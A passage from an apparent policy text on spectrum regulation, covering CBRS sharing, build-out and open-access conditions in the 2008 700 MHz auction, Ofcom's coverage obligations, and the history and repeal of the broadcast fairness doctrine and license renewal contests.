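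The military has to trust the coordinator to protect its radars, and commercial users have to trust it to treat them alike. The FCC built this trust gradually. At first it barred CBRS radios from zones along the coast, and it opened those zones only after approving sensors that could detect radar. It still reviews the operators, and in March 2026 it renewed one company's approval for five years after consulting NTIA (FCC, *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology Announce Certification Renewal*, 2026). Navaneetha Krishnan K and Harinisri V (2026) argue in *From Spectrum Regulation to Computational Enforcement* that regulators also need to be able to trace the software's decisions to the rules and data behind them.

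Finding companies willing to coordinate access may be harder. Google, which built the first prototype access system, stopped taking new customers in June 2026 and will close its service on June 10, 2027. Michael Calabrese of New America, who worked with Google on the original proposal, said the company had known that the business would not be very profitable, especially with several competitors. *CBRS Users Should Plan Early for a Spectrum Manager Switch, Federated Says* (Neenan, 2026) reports that one of those competitors, Federated Wireless, already had about 85 percent of the market in June 2026. Competition may do little to restrain a coordinator that large, and a failure in its system could interrupt most of the band.

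Monitoring is relatively easy in CBRS because sensors along the coast can detect a radar whenever it transmits, and commercial radios report their own positions and settings. But when a sensor cannot determine whether a radar is present, the access system must assume that it is, as the FCC's *Federated Wireless, Inc. Expedited Request for Emergency Waiver* (2026) explains. A storm that disables sensors can therefore shut down commercial radios just when people need them. In September 2026, Federated asked the FCC (2026) to suspend the sensor requirement in areas that Hurricane Lowell might affect.

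Tiered sharing also depends on users who can tolerate interruption. A factory far inland will rarely have to make way for a Navy radar, and a coastal internet provider may be able to switch to another channel. But a mobile carrier that promises continuous service along the coast has to keep other spectrum in reserve, so a CBRS license is worth less to it. Operators of shared computing clusters apply a similar rule when they pause low-priority jobs for urgent work.

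## Writing build-out and open-access conditions into a license

Most wireless licenses include a build-out requirement, a duty to put the spectrum to use. The "substantial service" test for CBRS priority licenses is one example. Some licenses also govern how the holder treats its customers or other companies.

A regulator writing a build-out or open-access condition has to specify what the license holder must do, how to measure it, the deadline, what counts as proof, and the penalty for failure. For example, a license might require the holder to provide a mobile signal of a stated strength to 75 percent of residents within ten years. The holder would file coverage maps as proof and, as a penalty, lose any area it had not served.

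### Numeric targets and "substantial service"

The FCC's rules describe substantial service as sound, favorable and "substantially above a level of mediocre service". The wording is deliberately vague because a population target makes little sense for an electric company that uses its license to read meters, or for a carrier that uses one to link its towers. Each can instead describe what it has built and argue that it is enough. But bidders cannot tell before an auction how much they will have to build, and officials have no clear line to enforce. The FCC often publishes examples of what it will accept, as it did for CBRS, and companies then treat the example as the target.

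A numeric target is clearer, but the choice of measure matters a great deal. Suppose a license covers 10,000 square miles and a million people:

| Part of the license area | Square miles | People |
|---|---|---|
| City | 500 | 500,000 |
| Towns | 1,500 | 250,000 |
| Countryside | 8,000 | 250,000 |

A company that serves only the city and the towns reaches 75 percent of the people and leaves 80 percent of the territory without service. *Testimony of Coleman Bazelon* (2008) calculates a similar pattern for real license areas, where a company could reach 75 percent of the population by covering an average of 23 to 34 percent of the land, depending on the size of the license areas. To cover 70 percent of the land, it would have to reach about 95 percent of the population.

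For some of the 700 megahertz licenses it sold in 2008, the FCC applied the stricter measure, coverage of land. Companies asked for the option of meeting a population target instead, but the FCC refused in 2013, reasoning that these frequencies travel far and suit rural areas (Federal Register, 2013). Bazelon thought the land targets might slow rural service. A company that does not want to serve a remote area can sell that part of its license, but the buyer inherits the deadline, so the area becomes harder to sell as the deadline approaches.

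The FCC relies mainly on license holders to report whether they have met their build-out requirements, according to GAO's *Spectrum Management* (2014), and automatically terminates a license if the holder does not certify that it has. In the five wireless services GAO examined, holders had met the requirement for 75 percent of licenses, and the FCC had generally terminated the rest. Holders had asked for more time on 9 percent of licenses, and the FCC granted 74 percent of those requests. These figures come from the FCC's license records, so they reflect what companies certified and don't measure how well phones worked in the places the companies claimed to cover.

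The 700 megahertz rules used milder penalties than termination. A company that missed its first deadline could have its license shortened, and at the final deadline it could lose the areas it had not served. Officials are more likely to impose these penalties because they do not disconnect existing customers.

### Two conditions in one auction

The 700 megahertz auction ran from January 24 to March 18, 2008, and sold frequencies that television stations were about to vacate. It raised about $19 billion. The four blocks suited to two-way mobile service carried different terms:

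| | A block | B block | C block | D block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum | 12 MHz | 12 MHz | 22 MHz | 10 MHz |
| Final coverage target | 70% of land | 70% of land | 75% of population | 99.3% of population |
| Special duty | None | None | Accept any device and application | Build a shared public-safety network |
| Reserve price | $1.81 billion | $1.38 billion | $4.64 billion | $1.33 billion |
| Result | $1.17 per MHz-pop | $2.70 per MHz-pop | $0.77 per MHz-pop | One bid of $472 million; unsold |

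At the time, American carriers largely decided which phones and applications worked on their networks. The C-block rules required the license holder to let customers use devices and applications of their choice. The holder could not lock phones to its own network, disable features such as Wi-Fi, or charge extra for outside devices and applications. Google, which wanted its software and services on every phone, had lobbied for these rules. The FCC rejected its request to also make the holder sell network capacity wholesale to other companies.

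To limit the revenue it might give up for openness, the FCC planned to offer the C block again without the open-access duty if bids failed to reach the reserve price. *The "Google Effect" in the FCC's 700 MHz Auction* (Brusco, Lopomo and Marx, 2008) shows that this gave a large carrier a reason to wait for the second auction. Suppose a carrier values the block at $5 billion with the duty and $8 billion without it, and no rival would pay more than $4 billion with the duty or $6 billion without it. If the carrier pays the reserve of about $4.6 billion, it gains $0.4 billion. If it waits, it can win the second auction at about $6 billion and gain $2 billion. It therefore stays out of the first auction, and the block is sold without the duty.

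A company that wants the duty can prevent this by bidding the reserve price itself. The carrier then has to outbid it or lose the license. Google did this on January 31, when it bid $4.71 billion for a package covering all 50 states, and it never bid again. Four days later Verizon overtook it with separate bids on the regional licenses in the package, and went on to win seven of the eight for $4.74 billion. Brusco and colleagues estimate that taking part in the auction cost Google about $13 million in lost earnings on its deposit. Google also risked having to buy the licenses, since few other companies were bidding for them.

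### What open access cost

Verizon paid much less per MHz-pop for the C block than other buyers paid for the A and B blocks. AT&T, which had bought many B-block licenses, argued that the open-access duty explained the gap between the B and C prices, about $1.90 per MHz-pop. Over the whole C block, that gap would come to almost $12 billion. Feld (2008), an advocate of open networks, told Congress that this was hard to believe.

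*Using Auction Results to Forecast the Impact of Wireless Carterfone Regulation* (Ford, Koutsky and Spiwak, 2008) gives a more careful estimate. It uses prices from this auction and one in 2006 to model how population, bandwidth and the size of license areas affected what bidders paid. The model predicted that the C block would have sold for $7.9 billion without the open-access duty. The block sold for about $4.75 billion, and the paper attributes the difference of $3.1 billion, or 40 percent, to the duty. Other versions of the model put the loss at just over $4 billion.

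The model also helps explain why AT&T's comparison was misleading. The B block lay next to frequencies that the FCC had sold earlier, and AT&T already held licenses there. A company that could join the two had good reason to pay more for the B block.

But Ford and colleagues' estimate has a similar weakness. The C block was the only one that carried the duty, but it was also the only one with package bidding, and its licenses covered such large regions that most companies could not afford them. Bazelon argues that these features kept competitors away and let Verizon win cheaply. Verizon beat Google's package bid by only about $30 million by bidding on regions separately, when a bid for the same package would have had to raise the price by $464 million. Verizon had also announced that it would open its whole network voluntarily, so it probably did not expect the duty to be very expensive.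 The $3.1 billion is better read as a high estimate of the duty's cost.

Lost auction revenue is also not the same as a loss to society. If carriers would pay billions more for a license that lets them restrict phones and applications, they presumably expect to recover the money from customers or from the makers of those products. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that gains from new devices and applications might outweigh the harm to carriers, but do not estimate those gains.

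### Disputes over tethering and locked phones

Before the auction, Verizon sued to overturn the open-access rules but failed. After the auction, the FCC's chairman said he would not extend the rules beyond the C block (The Register, 2008). Verizon thus became the only large carrier with these duties.

In 2011 the advocacy group Free Press complained that Verizon was blocking applications for tethering, which lets a phone supply an internet connection to a laptop. Verizon sold its own tethering service for $20 a month and had asked Google to keep rival applications out of its app store. In July 2012 Verizon paid $1.25 million to settle the FCC's investigation and agreed to let customers on usage-based plans tether without an extra fee. Those customers benefited, but the payment was less than 0.03 percent of what Verizon had bid for the licenses, and the case began only because an outside group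 had noticed the problem.

In 2019 Verizon asked the FCC to let it lock new phones for 60 days, despite the ban on locked phones, to deter thieves and people who bought phones under false identities. In *Service Rules for the 698-746, 747-762 and 777-792 MHz Bands* (2019), the FCC rejected Verizon's argument that the rule already permitted this, but granted a waiver.

On January 12, 2026, the FCC waived the 60-day limit as well. Verizon had said that trafficking in its phones cost it hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to Fierce Network's *Verizon wins FCC waiver on unlocked phones*. Verizon now has to follow only the industry's voluntary code. According to BGR's *Verizon Just Made Unlocking Your iPhone Or Android Phone Way Harder*, carriers following the code unlock prepaid phones after a year and other phones once the customer's contract ends, which may require the customer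 to pay off the phone first.

Verizon reasonably complained that requiring only one carrier to unlock its phones quickly gives thieves a reason to target that carrier. But Verizon knew about the rule when it bought the licenses, and other companies knew about it when they decided what to bid. Verizon no longer has to follow the rule, yet it has kept any discount the rule produced in the 2008 price.

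The rule remains in force, so Appalachian Wireless, a smaller company that leases C-block spectrum, had to request its own waiver (FCC, 2026). Verizon's waiver lasts until the FCC decides on an industry-wide approach. Republican senators have endorsed the agency's effort to write a uniform standard, according to Law360's *GOP Sens. Back FCC Cellphone 'Unlocking' Rules*.

### Why the D block did not sell

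Police and fire departments often could not talk to one another by radio during emergencies because their systems were incompatible. The FCC wanted the buyer of the D block to build a national network that would serve both them and paying customers. In an emergency, public-safety users would be able to take over capacity from the commercial service. In return, the buyer would be able to use neighboring public-safety frequencies when they were not in use.

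Qualcomm made the only bid, $472 million, about a third of the reserve price. Frontline Wireless, a start-up that had promoted the idea of a shared network, withdrew before the auction. Early proposals for such a partnership had asked for 30 megahertz for free. The FCC offered 10 megahertz and expected at least $1.33 billion for it.

Bazelon explains why a discount on the spectrum could not have paid for the network. Companies that lease spectrum typically pay 10 to 20 percent of the revenue they earn with it. If commercial service on the D block generated $10 billion in revenue, the spectrum would be worth $1 billion to $2 billion, and even a free license could not make up for public-safety duties that cost more than that. Bidders also could not calculate the cost of these duties, because the winner would have to negotiate important terms with public-safety representatives after the auction.

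Congress gave the D block to public safety in 2012 and set up an authority, FirstNet, to build the network. FirstNet's 2017 contract with AT&T gave the company $6.5 billion in public money and the use of 20 megahertz of spectrum. The government thus paid openly for much of its shared network.

### Britain's 98 percent obligation

When the British regulator Ofcom auctioned 4G licenses in 2013, it required the holder of one license to provide indoor service to 98 percent of the population by the end of 2017. Telefónica won that license and met the obligation on time. Yet when Ofcom measured coverage in 2018, it found that Telefónica provided good indoor coverage to only 95 percent of premises.

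The handbook *Spectrum Auctions* explains how both could be true. Indoor reception depends on wall thickness and is hard to check, so the license specified outdoor signal strength. In some buildings that signal reached only the rooms near a window. Telefónica met this requirement, but the public had heard a different promise.

British licenses sold in 2000 carried an even looser obligation. They required 3G coverage of 80 percent of the population by the end of 2007 but did not specify the quality of service. Ofcom decided how to measure compliance less than a year before the deadline.

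The 2013 auction also put a price on the obligation. Ofcom had estimated that meeting it might cost £200 million and cut the license's starting price by that amount. The discount shrank to zero during the bidding, and Telefónica offered the same price for the spectrum with the obligation as without it.

### Cheap benefits or a hidden tax

Telefónica's bid suggests that license conditions can secure public benefits cheaply, since the government obtained a legal commitment to wide coverage, apparently without giving up revenue. But a company will also accept an obligation without a discount if it already plans to meet it. In that case, the condition protects the public against a change of plan but adds little coverage. Telefónica did have wider 4G coverage than its rivals in 2018, which could reflect either the obligation or its own strategy.

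Critics call license conditions a hidden tax because they lower bids, and no budget records the revenue the public loses. The 700 megahertz auction provides some evidence for this. *The Determinants of Prices in the FCC's 700 MHz Spectrum Auction* (Madden, Bohlin and colleagues, 2014) found that stricter build-out requirements reduced license prices. Bazelon expected the effect to be small, since a cost ten years away matters little to a bidder today. Coverage targets also give large established companies an advantage, as they did for Telus in the Canadian simulation.

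The two criticisms are in tension. A duty that a company can satisfy on paper costs it little and should not reduce bids much, so a duty that does reduce bids substantially probably requires the company to do something it would rather not do. The worst result is a duty that lowers the auction price but that the regulator later waives or fails to enforce.

A regulator can design an auction to reveal what a duty costs. In 2018 Ofcom proposed offering two coverage obligations separately from the spectrum. Operators would have bid the smallest discount they would accept for taking one on, up to a maximum of £300 million to £400 million. The company able to extend coverage most cheaply could then have won an obligation even if it did not want a particular block of spectrum. Ofcom dropped the plan after the four mobile operators agreed with the government in 2020 to extend rural coverage. The government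 contributed more than £500 million for places that no operator served.

### Conditions that holders met and conditions that failed

Companies generally met conditions that fitted their own business plans. Verizon built its national 4G network on the C block, and by 2013 it had reached far more than the 75 percent of the population that its licenses required. Verizon knew the target before it bid and could meet it without anyone else's cooperation, and the regulator could check its coverage maps against a fixed number. A coverage target of this kind works best as protection against idle spectrum. It does much less for places that a company would not otherwise serve, unless the target includes them, as one based on land area does.

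The D-block condition failed before it bound any company, because it cost more than the license was worth and left essential terms to later negotiation. The open-access duty was affordable, but it required Verizon to act against its commercial interest for as long as it held the license. No single filing could prove compliance, so enforcement depended on complaints. Verizon also had a growing reason to ask for relief, because its competitors had no such duty. A regulator that wants such a duty to last should apply it to every competing company and assign someone to test for violations.

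## Duties on broadcasters and the fairness doctrine

Broadcasters have had duties about what they put on the air. The most disputed was the fairness doctrine, an FCC policy that required stations to cover controversial public issues and air contrasting views on them. The FCC announced it in 1949 and dropped it in 1987.

### A free license in return for public service

The usual justification for these duties is the public trustee theory, under which a broadcaster uses the airwaves free and in return serves its community. The FCC restated this bargain in May 2026, according to TV Technology's *FCC Reminds Broadcasters of Their Public Interest Obligations*. It noted that companies pay billions at auction for the kind of spectrum broadcasters use free, and said that broadcasters voluntarily accept the duties in exchange.

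In practice, many owners have these duties even though they paid for their licenses. Many bought their stations from earlier holders at market prices, and since 1999 the FCC has auctioned new commercial licenses. A trustee also does not normally keep the value of what it manages, yet in the incentive auction broadcasters kept the billions of dollars they received for giving up rights that the government had mostly granted for free.

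Congress and the FCC defined some of the duties much more exactly than others:

| Duty | What a station had to do | How exact it was |
|---|---|---|
| Local and public-affairs programs | Serve the needs of its community | Percentage guidelines for radio until 1981, then a general duty |
| Equal time | Give rival candidates the same opportunity to use the station | Exact about the trigger, less so about the exemptions |
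| Access for federal candidates | Sell them reasonable amounts of time, at its lowest rate just before elections | Exact about price, vague about amount |
| Children's television | Air educational programs and limit advertising in children's shows | No set amount of programming in 1990, three hours a week from 1996 |
| Fairness doctrine | Cover controversial issues and air contrasting views | No set amount |

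According to Hazlett and Sosa's *"Chilling" the Internet?* (1998), the FCC's radio guidelines called for 8 percent non-entertainment programming on AM stations and 6 percent on FM. News, talk and public affairs counted toward the total. Stations also had to survey community leaders about local problems and document what they had broadcast in response. The FCC ended these requirements for radio in 1981 and for television in 1984, and instead asked radio stations for an annual list of five to ten issues they had covered.

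The equal-time rule dates from 1927 and is now section 315 of the Communications Act. If a station lets one candidate use its airtime, it must offer the same opportunity to every other legally qualified candidate for that office. Rivals must be offered the same amount of time on the same terms, including for free if the first candidate paid nothing. The station may not censor what the candidates say.

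In 1959 Congress exempted newscasts, news interviews, most news documentaries and live coverage of news events from the equal-time rule for candidates. In *Broadcast Fairness*, Rowan (1984), a former NBC News correspondent, argues that the exemptions favored the two main parties, because stations could interview their candidates and ignore others. He concludes that Congress wrote the candidate rules to protect its own members.

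The equal-time rule still affects what stations show. Zlotlow recounts that during California's 2003 election for governor, broadcasters kept Arnold Schwarzenegger's films off the air because more than 100 other candidates could have claimed time. The exemptions are harder to apply than the basic rule. That year the FCC decided that Howard Stern's radio show, known for its crude comedy, qualified as a news program.

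### How the fairness doctrine worked

In 1940 the FCC criticized a Boston station for endorsing candidates and in effect forbade stations to broadcast editorials. Its 1949 report reversed this policy and set out the fairness doctrine, which required stations to devote a reasonable amount of time to controversial issues of public importance and to give a reasonable opportunity for contrasting views on those issues.

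Under the fairness doctrine, the station chose the issues, the format and the speakers. Unlike the equal-time rule, the doctrine did not entitle each side to the same number of minutes or any particular person to appear. But if nobody would pay to present the other side, the station had to present it at its own expense.

The personal-attack rule, which the FCC added to its regulations in 1967, applied when someone attacked the honesty or character of an identified person or group during a discussion of a controversial issue. The station had a week to send the target a notice, a script or tape of the attack, and an offer of airtime to respond. The rule exempted news programs and attacks by candidates on one another. A companion rule gave a station 24 hours to notify a candidate it had opposed in an editorial, or the rivals of one it had endorsed.

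A listener who thought a station had been unfair had to complain first to the station and then to the FCC. The complaint had to name the station, the issue, and the date and time of the program. It also had to explain why the coverage was one-sided and state whether the station had aired other views or planned to. If these facts would prove a violation unless rebutted, the FCC asked the station to respond. It then decided whether the station had acted reasonably and in good faith. If the station had not, the FCC usually told it to broadcast more on the neglected side.

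In fiscal year 1973, the FCC received about 2,400 fairness doctrine complaints and asked stations to respond to only 94 of them, or 4 percent, according to *American Security Council Education Foundation v. Federal Communications Commission* (1979), a decision by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court.

That case shows how hard it was to measure balance. The foundation examined a year of the *CBS Evening News* and sorted every sentence about national security into one of three positions. It found that 62 percent of the sentences suggested that the government overestimated the threat to the country or should do less about defense, while under 4 percent suggested the opposite. The FCC dismissed the complaint because "national security" was not a well-defined issue, and the D.C. Circuit agreed. The foundation had combined arms control, the Vietnam War, amnesty for draft evaders and President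 Nixon's trip to China, even though a viewer would not take a report on amnesty as an answer to one on arms control.

Narrower issues were easier to judge, but officials still had to interpret what people had said. James McKinney, who ran the FCC bureau responsible for broadcasting, described his staff timing each side with stopwatches and debating whether an advertisement supported nuclear power or a related cause. Anyone who demanded that an AI model be politically neutral would face similar classification problems.

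The FCC rarely punished stations for unfairness. It declined to fine them for breaking the general doctrine, though it could fine them under the personal-attack rule, as Rowan explains. In 1970 it refused to renew the license of Brandywine-Main Line Radio partly for fairness violations, but the D.C. Circuit upheld that decision on other grounds. The duty to cover controversial issues at all was even weaker, and by 1979 the FCC had ruled against a station for breaching it only once.

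### Red Lion and the scarcity argument

In November 1964 WGCB, a small Pennsylvania radio station, broadcast a program in which the evangelist Billy James Hargis attacked Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a book critical of Barry Goldwater, that year's Republican presidential candidate. Cook asked for free time to reply. The station offered to sell him the time for $7.50, the price Hargis had paid, but the FCC ordered the station to let Cook reply whether or not he paid.

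The Supreme Court upheld the order without dissent in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), along with the personal-attack and editorial rules. The Court reasoned that if 100 people want to broadcast and only 10 frequencies are available, the 10 who get licenses have no better constitutional claim to them than the 90 the government has to turn away. The government could have made all 100 share the frequencies by the hour or the week so, it said, the government could take the milder step of making a license holder share some airtime. The Court put the public's right to hear a range of views above the broadcaster's right to choose them.

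The broadcasters warned of a chilling effect, in which stations would avoid controversial issues if covering them meant having to give away airtime. The U.S. Supreme Court called this danger "at best speculative" and noted that the FCC could require stations to cover such issues if they began avoiding them. But the Court said it would reconsider if experience showed that the doctrine reduced the volume and quality of coverage.

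Coase had attacked the scarcity argument ten years earlier in his article on the FCC. He pointed out that almost every economic good is scarce, in that people would use more of it than exists if it were free. Paper, printing presses and land are all scarce, and people get them by paying. In the Court's example, 100 people may want licenses if they are free, but only ten will at a high enough price. Scarcity therefore means that society needs some way to choose among users, but it does not show that the government should supervise what those users say.

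Coase's argument defeats the simplest version of the Court's reasoning, but not a version based on legal exclusion. A newspaper's critics may start their own paper without permission, even if few can afford to, whereas a broadcaster's critics commit an offense if they transmit without a license. The government can argue that when it excludes everyone else by law, it may attach conditions to the privilege it creates. This argument would apply even to a license bought at auction.

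Five years after *Red Lion*, the Court reached the opposite result for newspapers. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), it unanimously struck down a Florida law that gave candidates a right to reply to newspaper attacks. The FCC's *Fairness Report* (1985) quotes the Court's reasoning that editors "might well conclude that the safe course is to avoid controversy." In *Red Lion*, the Court had treated nearly the same prediction about broadcasters as speculation. The *Tornillo* Court also objected to officials intruding on an editor's choice of what to print. Many American cities by then had one daily newspaper and several broadcast stations, so the number of outlets could not justify treating newspapers and broadcasters differently.

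### How administrations used the doctrine

The justices did not know how the *Red Lion* case had begun. The Democratic National Committee had ordered 50,000 copies of Cook's book in advance to make sure it was published. The committee was also monitoring conservative radio, and it alerted Cook to the Hargis broadcast and helped him file complaints, according to Hazlett and Sosa, who draw on a 1975 book by the broadcaster Fred Friendly.

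The party had begun demanding replies during the 1963 debate over the nuclear test-ban treaty and continued through the 1964 election. Its campaign produced 1,035 letters to stations and 1,678 hours of free airtime. Bill Ruder, an official in the Kennedy administration, later said the strategy was to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found their programs too expensive to continue. The free airtime also let listeners hear the other side, which was the doctrine's purpose. But one of the party's lawyers reported privately that if the demands continued all year, many small stations would start dropping the programs. Most stations that carried Hargis did drop him.

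Republicans also used the doctrine. In October 1969 Jeb Magruder, an aide to President Nixon, counted 21 times in 30 days that the president had asked his staff to act against unfair coverage. Another aide, Charles Colson, called CBS executives about once a month for two and a half years. In 1973 CBS stopped following presidential speeches with immediate analysis, though it resumed within months. Its chairman, William Paley, denied that the White House had influenced the decision.

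This is strong evidence of what officials intended but weaker evidence of what the doctrine itself achieved. Nixon's staff also threatened to obstruct the renewal of station licenses, so nobody can separate the effect of fairness complaints from the effect of those threats. Such disputes have continued since the doctrine ended, as the 2026 conflict between the FCC and ABC shows.

### The repeal

By 1985 the FCC had concluded that the doctrine reduced coverage of controversial issues. Part of its evidence was the cost of answering complaints. KREM-TV in Spokane, Washington, spent at least $20,000 on lawyers and about 480 hours of managers' and journalists' time to defeat one complaint. The legal bill was roughly 12 percent of the average Spokane television station's profit in 1972, when the city's three stations together earned about $494,000. NBC spent about $100,000 over four years defending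 a prize-winning documentary about pensions.

A station could lose money by airing controversial programs even if it was sure to win every complaint, because answering complaints was expensive. Suppose a series on a local dispute would earn $1,000 more than music but carry a one-in-ten chance of a complaint that costs $20,000 to answer. The expected cost of $2,000 exceeds the extra earnings, so the station plays music. The duty to cover controversial issues should have prevented stations from avoiding them, but the FCC hardly ever enforced it.

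The FCC also argued that the public had gained many more sources of information. The share of television households that could receive at least nine broadcast signals had risen from 21 percent in 1972 to 64 percent in 1984. But the agency kept the doctrine in 1985 because it was unsure whether Congress had written the doctrine into law in 1959.

The FCC stopped enforcing the fairness doctrine in August 1987, when it ruled on a dispute from Syracuse, New York. In 1982 the station WTVH ran advertisements calling a nuclear power plant a sound investment, and the Syracuse Peace Council complained that it had not aired the other side. The FCC at first agreed. The station's owner, Meredith, argued that the doctrine was unconstitutional, and in January 1987 the D.C. Circuit ordered the FCC to consider that defense. The court had meanwhile ruled in a separate case that Congress had not made the doctrine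 mandatory. In 1987 Congress passed a bill to make it mandatory, but President Reagan vetoed it. That August the FCC ruled for Meredith.

In *Syracuse Peace Council v. Federal Communications Commission* (1989), the appeals court upheld the repeal of the fairness doctrine as a reasonable policy judgment, without deciding whether the doctrine was constitutional. The court accepted the FCC's finding that the doctrine often deterred speech. But it doubted that anyone could know whether the doctrine reduced coverage overall, because nobody had a way to weigh the replies the doctrine produced against the programs it discouraged.

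The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1990, so *Red Lion* remained in force. The personal-attack and editorial rules also survived for another decade. In 1998 the FCC deadlocked over repealing them, and two commissioners expressed their frustration in a *Joint Statement* (Powell and Furchtgott-Roth 1998). In 2000 the D.C. Circuit ordered the agency to abolish both rules (Magarian 2012).

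### What happened to radio

Hazlett and Sosa (1997), in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, tested the claim that the doctrine had suppressed discussion by comparing radio station formats before and after the repeal. They used an industry yearbook that listed each station's main formats from 1975 to 1995, counting any format that filled more than 20 hours a week. They grouped the formats into music, information, religion, foreign-language and mixed.

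Information formats (news, talk and public affairs) rose from 4.3 percent of AM formats in 1975 to 27.6 percent in 1995, with about nine-tenths of the increase coming after 1987. On FM, the share rose only from 4.6 to 7.4 percent over the same period. The economists found a statistically significant change in AM programming after the repeal of the fairness doctrine, whereas the end of the percentage guidelines in 1981 had made little difference.

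Music's move to FM, the obvious rival explanation, does not seem to be the whole explanation, because talk should then have expanded sooner. AM stations that lost their music audience to FM's better sound had to find something else to broadcast, and speech loses little on AM. But FM had already overtaken AM in total listening by 1979, and the information share on AM rose by only about two points between 1975 and 1987.

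The repeal cannot be the whole explanation either, because FM stations gained the same freedom and changed much less. On AM, religious, foreign-language and mixed formats together grew from about 5 to 21 percent, which suggests that stations were leaving music for several reasons. Satellite distribution also let one host reach hundreds of stations cheaply, and Rush Limbaugh's talk show went national in 1988. Most likely, FM competition and cheap national programs gave AM stations a reason to try talk, and the repeal made it less risky.

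The personal-attack rule complicates the case against reply duties, because talk radio grew rapidly while that rule was still in force. The study also counted formats without examining what people said on the air. A station that broadcast one political view all day counted as informational, just like one that aired debates. The figures are good evidence that stations offered more talk after the repeal, but they cannot show whether listeners heard more opposing views.

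### The defenders' case

Supporters of the doctrine begin with the power that a license gives its holder. The Court noted in *Red Lion* that, without a duty to air other views, station owners could sell time only to the highest bidders and admit only people they agreed with, while the law kept everyone else off their frequencies. The doctrine required stations to air more speech without forbidding any, and left them free to express their own opinions and choose how to present the others.

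Defenders can also argue that the burden was small. The United States had roughly 8,000 stations in 1973, and 94 complaints required a response that year. At that rate, the average station would have had to answer one about every 85 years. If each response cost $20,000, its expected legal bill was about $235 a year. Stations that sought controversy faced a higher risk, and the FCC replied that nearly all stations also spent time and money negotiating with people who never filed a formal complaint. But such a low average cost makes it hard to believe that the doctrine silenced most of the industry.

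The United Church of Christ led the attack on the FCC's evidence that the fairness doctrine chilled speech. It objected that much of the evidence was anecdotes from broadcasters, who wanted the doctrine gone. Another group had dismissed 33 of the broadcasters' 56 examples, some because the public had received more information, not less. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the examples were not a valid statistical sample, but noted that nobody had better evidence for either side or had suggested how to collect it.

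The growth in the number of stations only partly rebuts the case for the doctrine. The FCC counted the views available across a whole market, but the doctrine was meant to reach each station's audience. Even where a town's stations together offer every opinion, a listener who stays with one of them may hear only one side. Henry Geller, a former FCC general counsel, and Donna Lampert proposed a milder version, under which the agency would review fairness only when a license came up for renewal and penalize only deliberate or reckless unfairness. The FCC rejected this because it thought that stations would fear a threat to their licenses more than an occasional order to broadcast a reply.

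Opponents of these duties gained legal support in 2024, when the Supreme Court wrote in a case about state social media laws that it is not the government's job to decide the right balance of private expression. Szóka and Cohn (2026) argue in *Opposition of TechFreedom to Petitions to Deny* that this principle also protects broadcasters, however much of *Red Lion* is still good law. The FCC still relies on the older view that holding a license limits a broadcaster's rights.

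### Three hours a week for children

The Children's Television Act of 1990 limited advertising during children's programs and required the FCC to consider, when renewing a station's license, whether the station had served children's educational needs. The FCC's first rules did not specify how much educational programming was enough, and some stations listed cartoons, such as *The Flintstones* and *The Jetsons*, as educational.

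In 1996 the FCC adopted a guideline of three hours of educational programming a week. A program counted if education was a significant purpose and it ran for at least half an hour in a regular weekly slot between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. A station that met the guideline could expect routine approval on this point when it renewed its license.

Officials could check the hours from a schedule without weighing one opinion against another. But a station could meet the guideline with programs that taught little.

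The guideline also gave the FCC a rule it was willing to enforce with financial penalties. In 2007 Univision, a Spanish-language network, agreed to pay $24 million after its stations counted soap operas toward the three hours.

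## Renewing licenses and enforcing public-interest duties

A broadcast license runs for a fixed term, so the FCC can regularly check whether a station has met its duties. Until 1996, opponents had two ways to contest a renewal. They could file a petition to deny, arguing that the station did not deserve another term, or they could apply for the channel themselves and demand a comparative hearing.

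Very few stations lost their licenses. Researchers writing in the *Journal of Broadcasting* counted 78 stations that were refused renewal or had their licenses revoked mid-term between 1934 and 1969, and 64 more between 1970 and 1978. Roughly 8,000 stations held three-year licenses, so the FCC handled about 24,000 renewals in those last nine years, and about one station lost its license for every 375 renewals. Most of the stations that lost their licenses were small radio stations, and the usual offense was lying to the FCC, not airing poor programs.

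### WLBT and the right to object

WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, supported segregation on the air. In 1955 it interrupted a network program featuring the civil rights lawyer Thurgood Marshall and showed a sign that blamed cable trouble. About 45 percent of the people in its main service area were black. In 1964 the United Church of Christ recruited volunteers to monitor a week of WLBT's programs and, with two local black leaders, asked the FCC not to renew its license.

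The FCC accepted objections only from people who would suffer economic injury or electrical interference, which in practice meant other broadcasters, so it would not let representatives of the audience take part. It renewed the station's license for one year on condition that the station improve. In 1966 the appeals court in Washington ruled that responsible representatives of the audience could object too, and ordered a hearing. Judge Warren Burger wrote that the FCC could no longer assume it was able to protect listeners without their help.

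The FCC held the hearing and renewed the license again. In 1969 the court threw out that renewal because the FCC had treated the viewers as adversaries and put the burden of proof on them instead of the station. It ordered the FCC to invite new applicants. A nonprofit group with black and white directors ran the station from 1971, and the contest for the permanent license lasted until about 1980.

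WLBT's owner lost its license only because outsiders gathered the evidence and a court twice overruled the regulator. The right to object to a renewal also gave viewers bargaining power. In 1969, local black groups dropped their petition against renewing the license of KTAL-TV, which served Texarkana, after the station promised to cover their communities and hire black reporters.

### WHDH and the renewal expectancy

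Broadcasters worried more about rival applicants. In January 1969 the FCC took Channel 5 in Boston away from WHDH, owned by the *Herald-Traveler* newspaper, and gave it to a local group called Boston Broadcasters. WHDH had run the station since 1957, but mostly on temporary permits, because its president had met privately with the FCC's chairman while the original application was pending. The FCC therefore compared WHDH with its rivals much as if they were all newcomers, and its newspaper ownership counted against it under the 1965 criteria. WHDH left the air in 1972. Ten years later Boston Broadcasters sold its station for $220 million.

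The FCC called the case exceptional, but the trade magazine *Broadcasting* warned that stations worth $3 billion were at risk. Senator John Pastore introduced a bill to bar rival applications unless the FCC had already refused to renew a station's license. In January 1970 the FCC adopted a milder policy, under which a station that had provided "substantial service" would win renewal without a full comparison with its challengers. The appeals court struck this down in *Citizens Communications Center v. FCC* (1971), because *Ashbacker* entitled a challenger to a full hearing. The court added that superior past service should count heavily in the station's favor.

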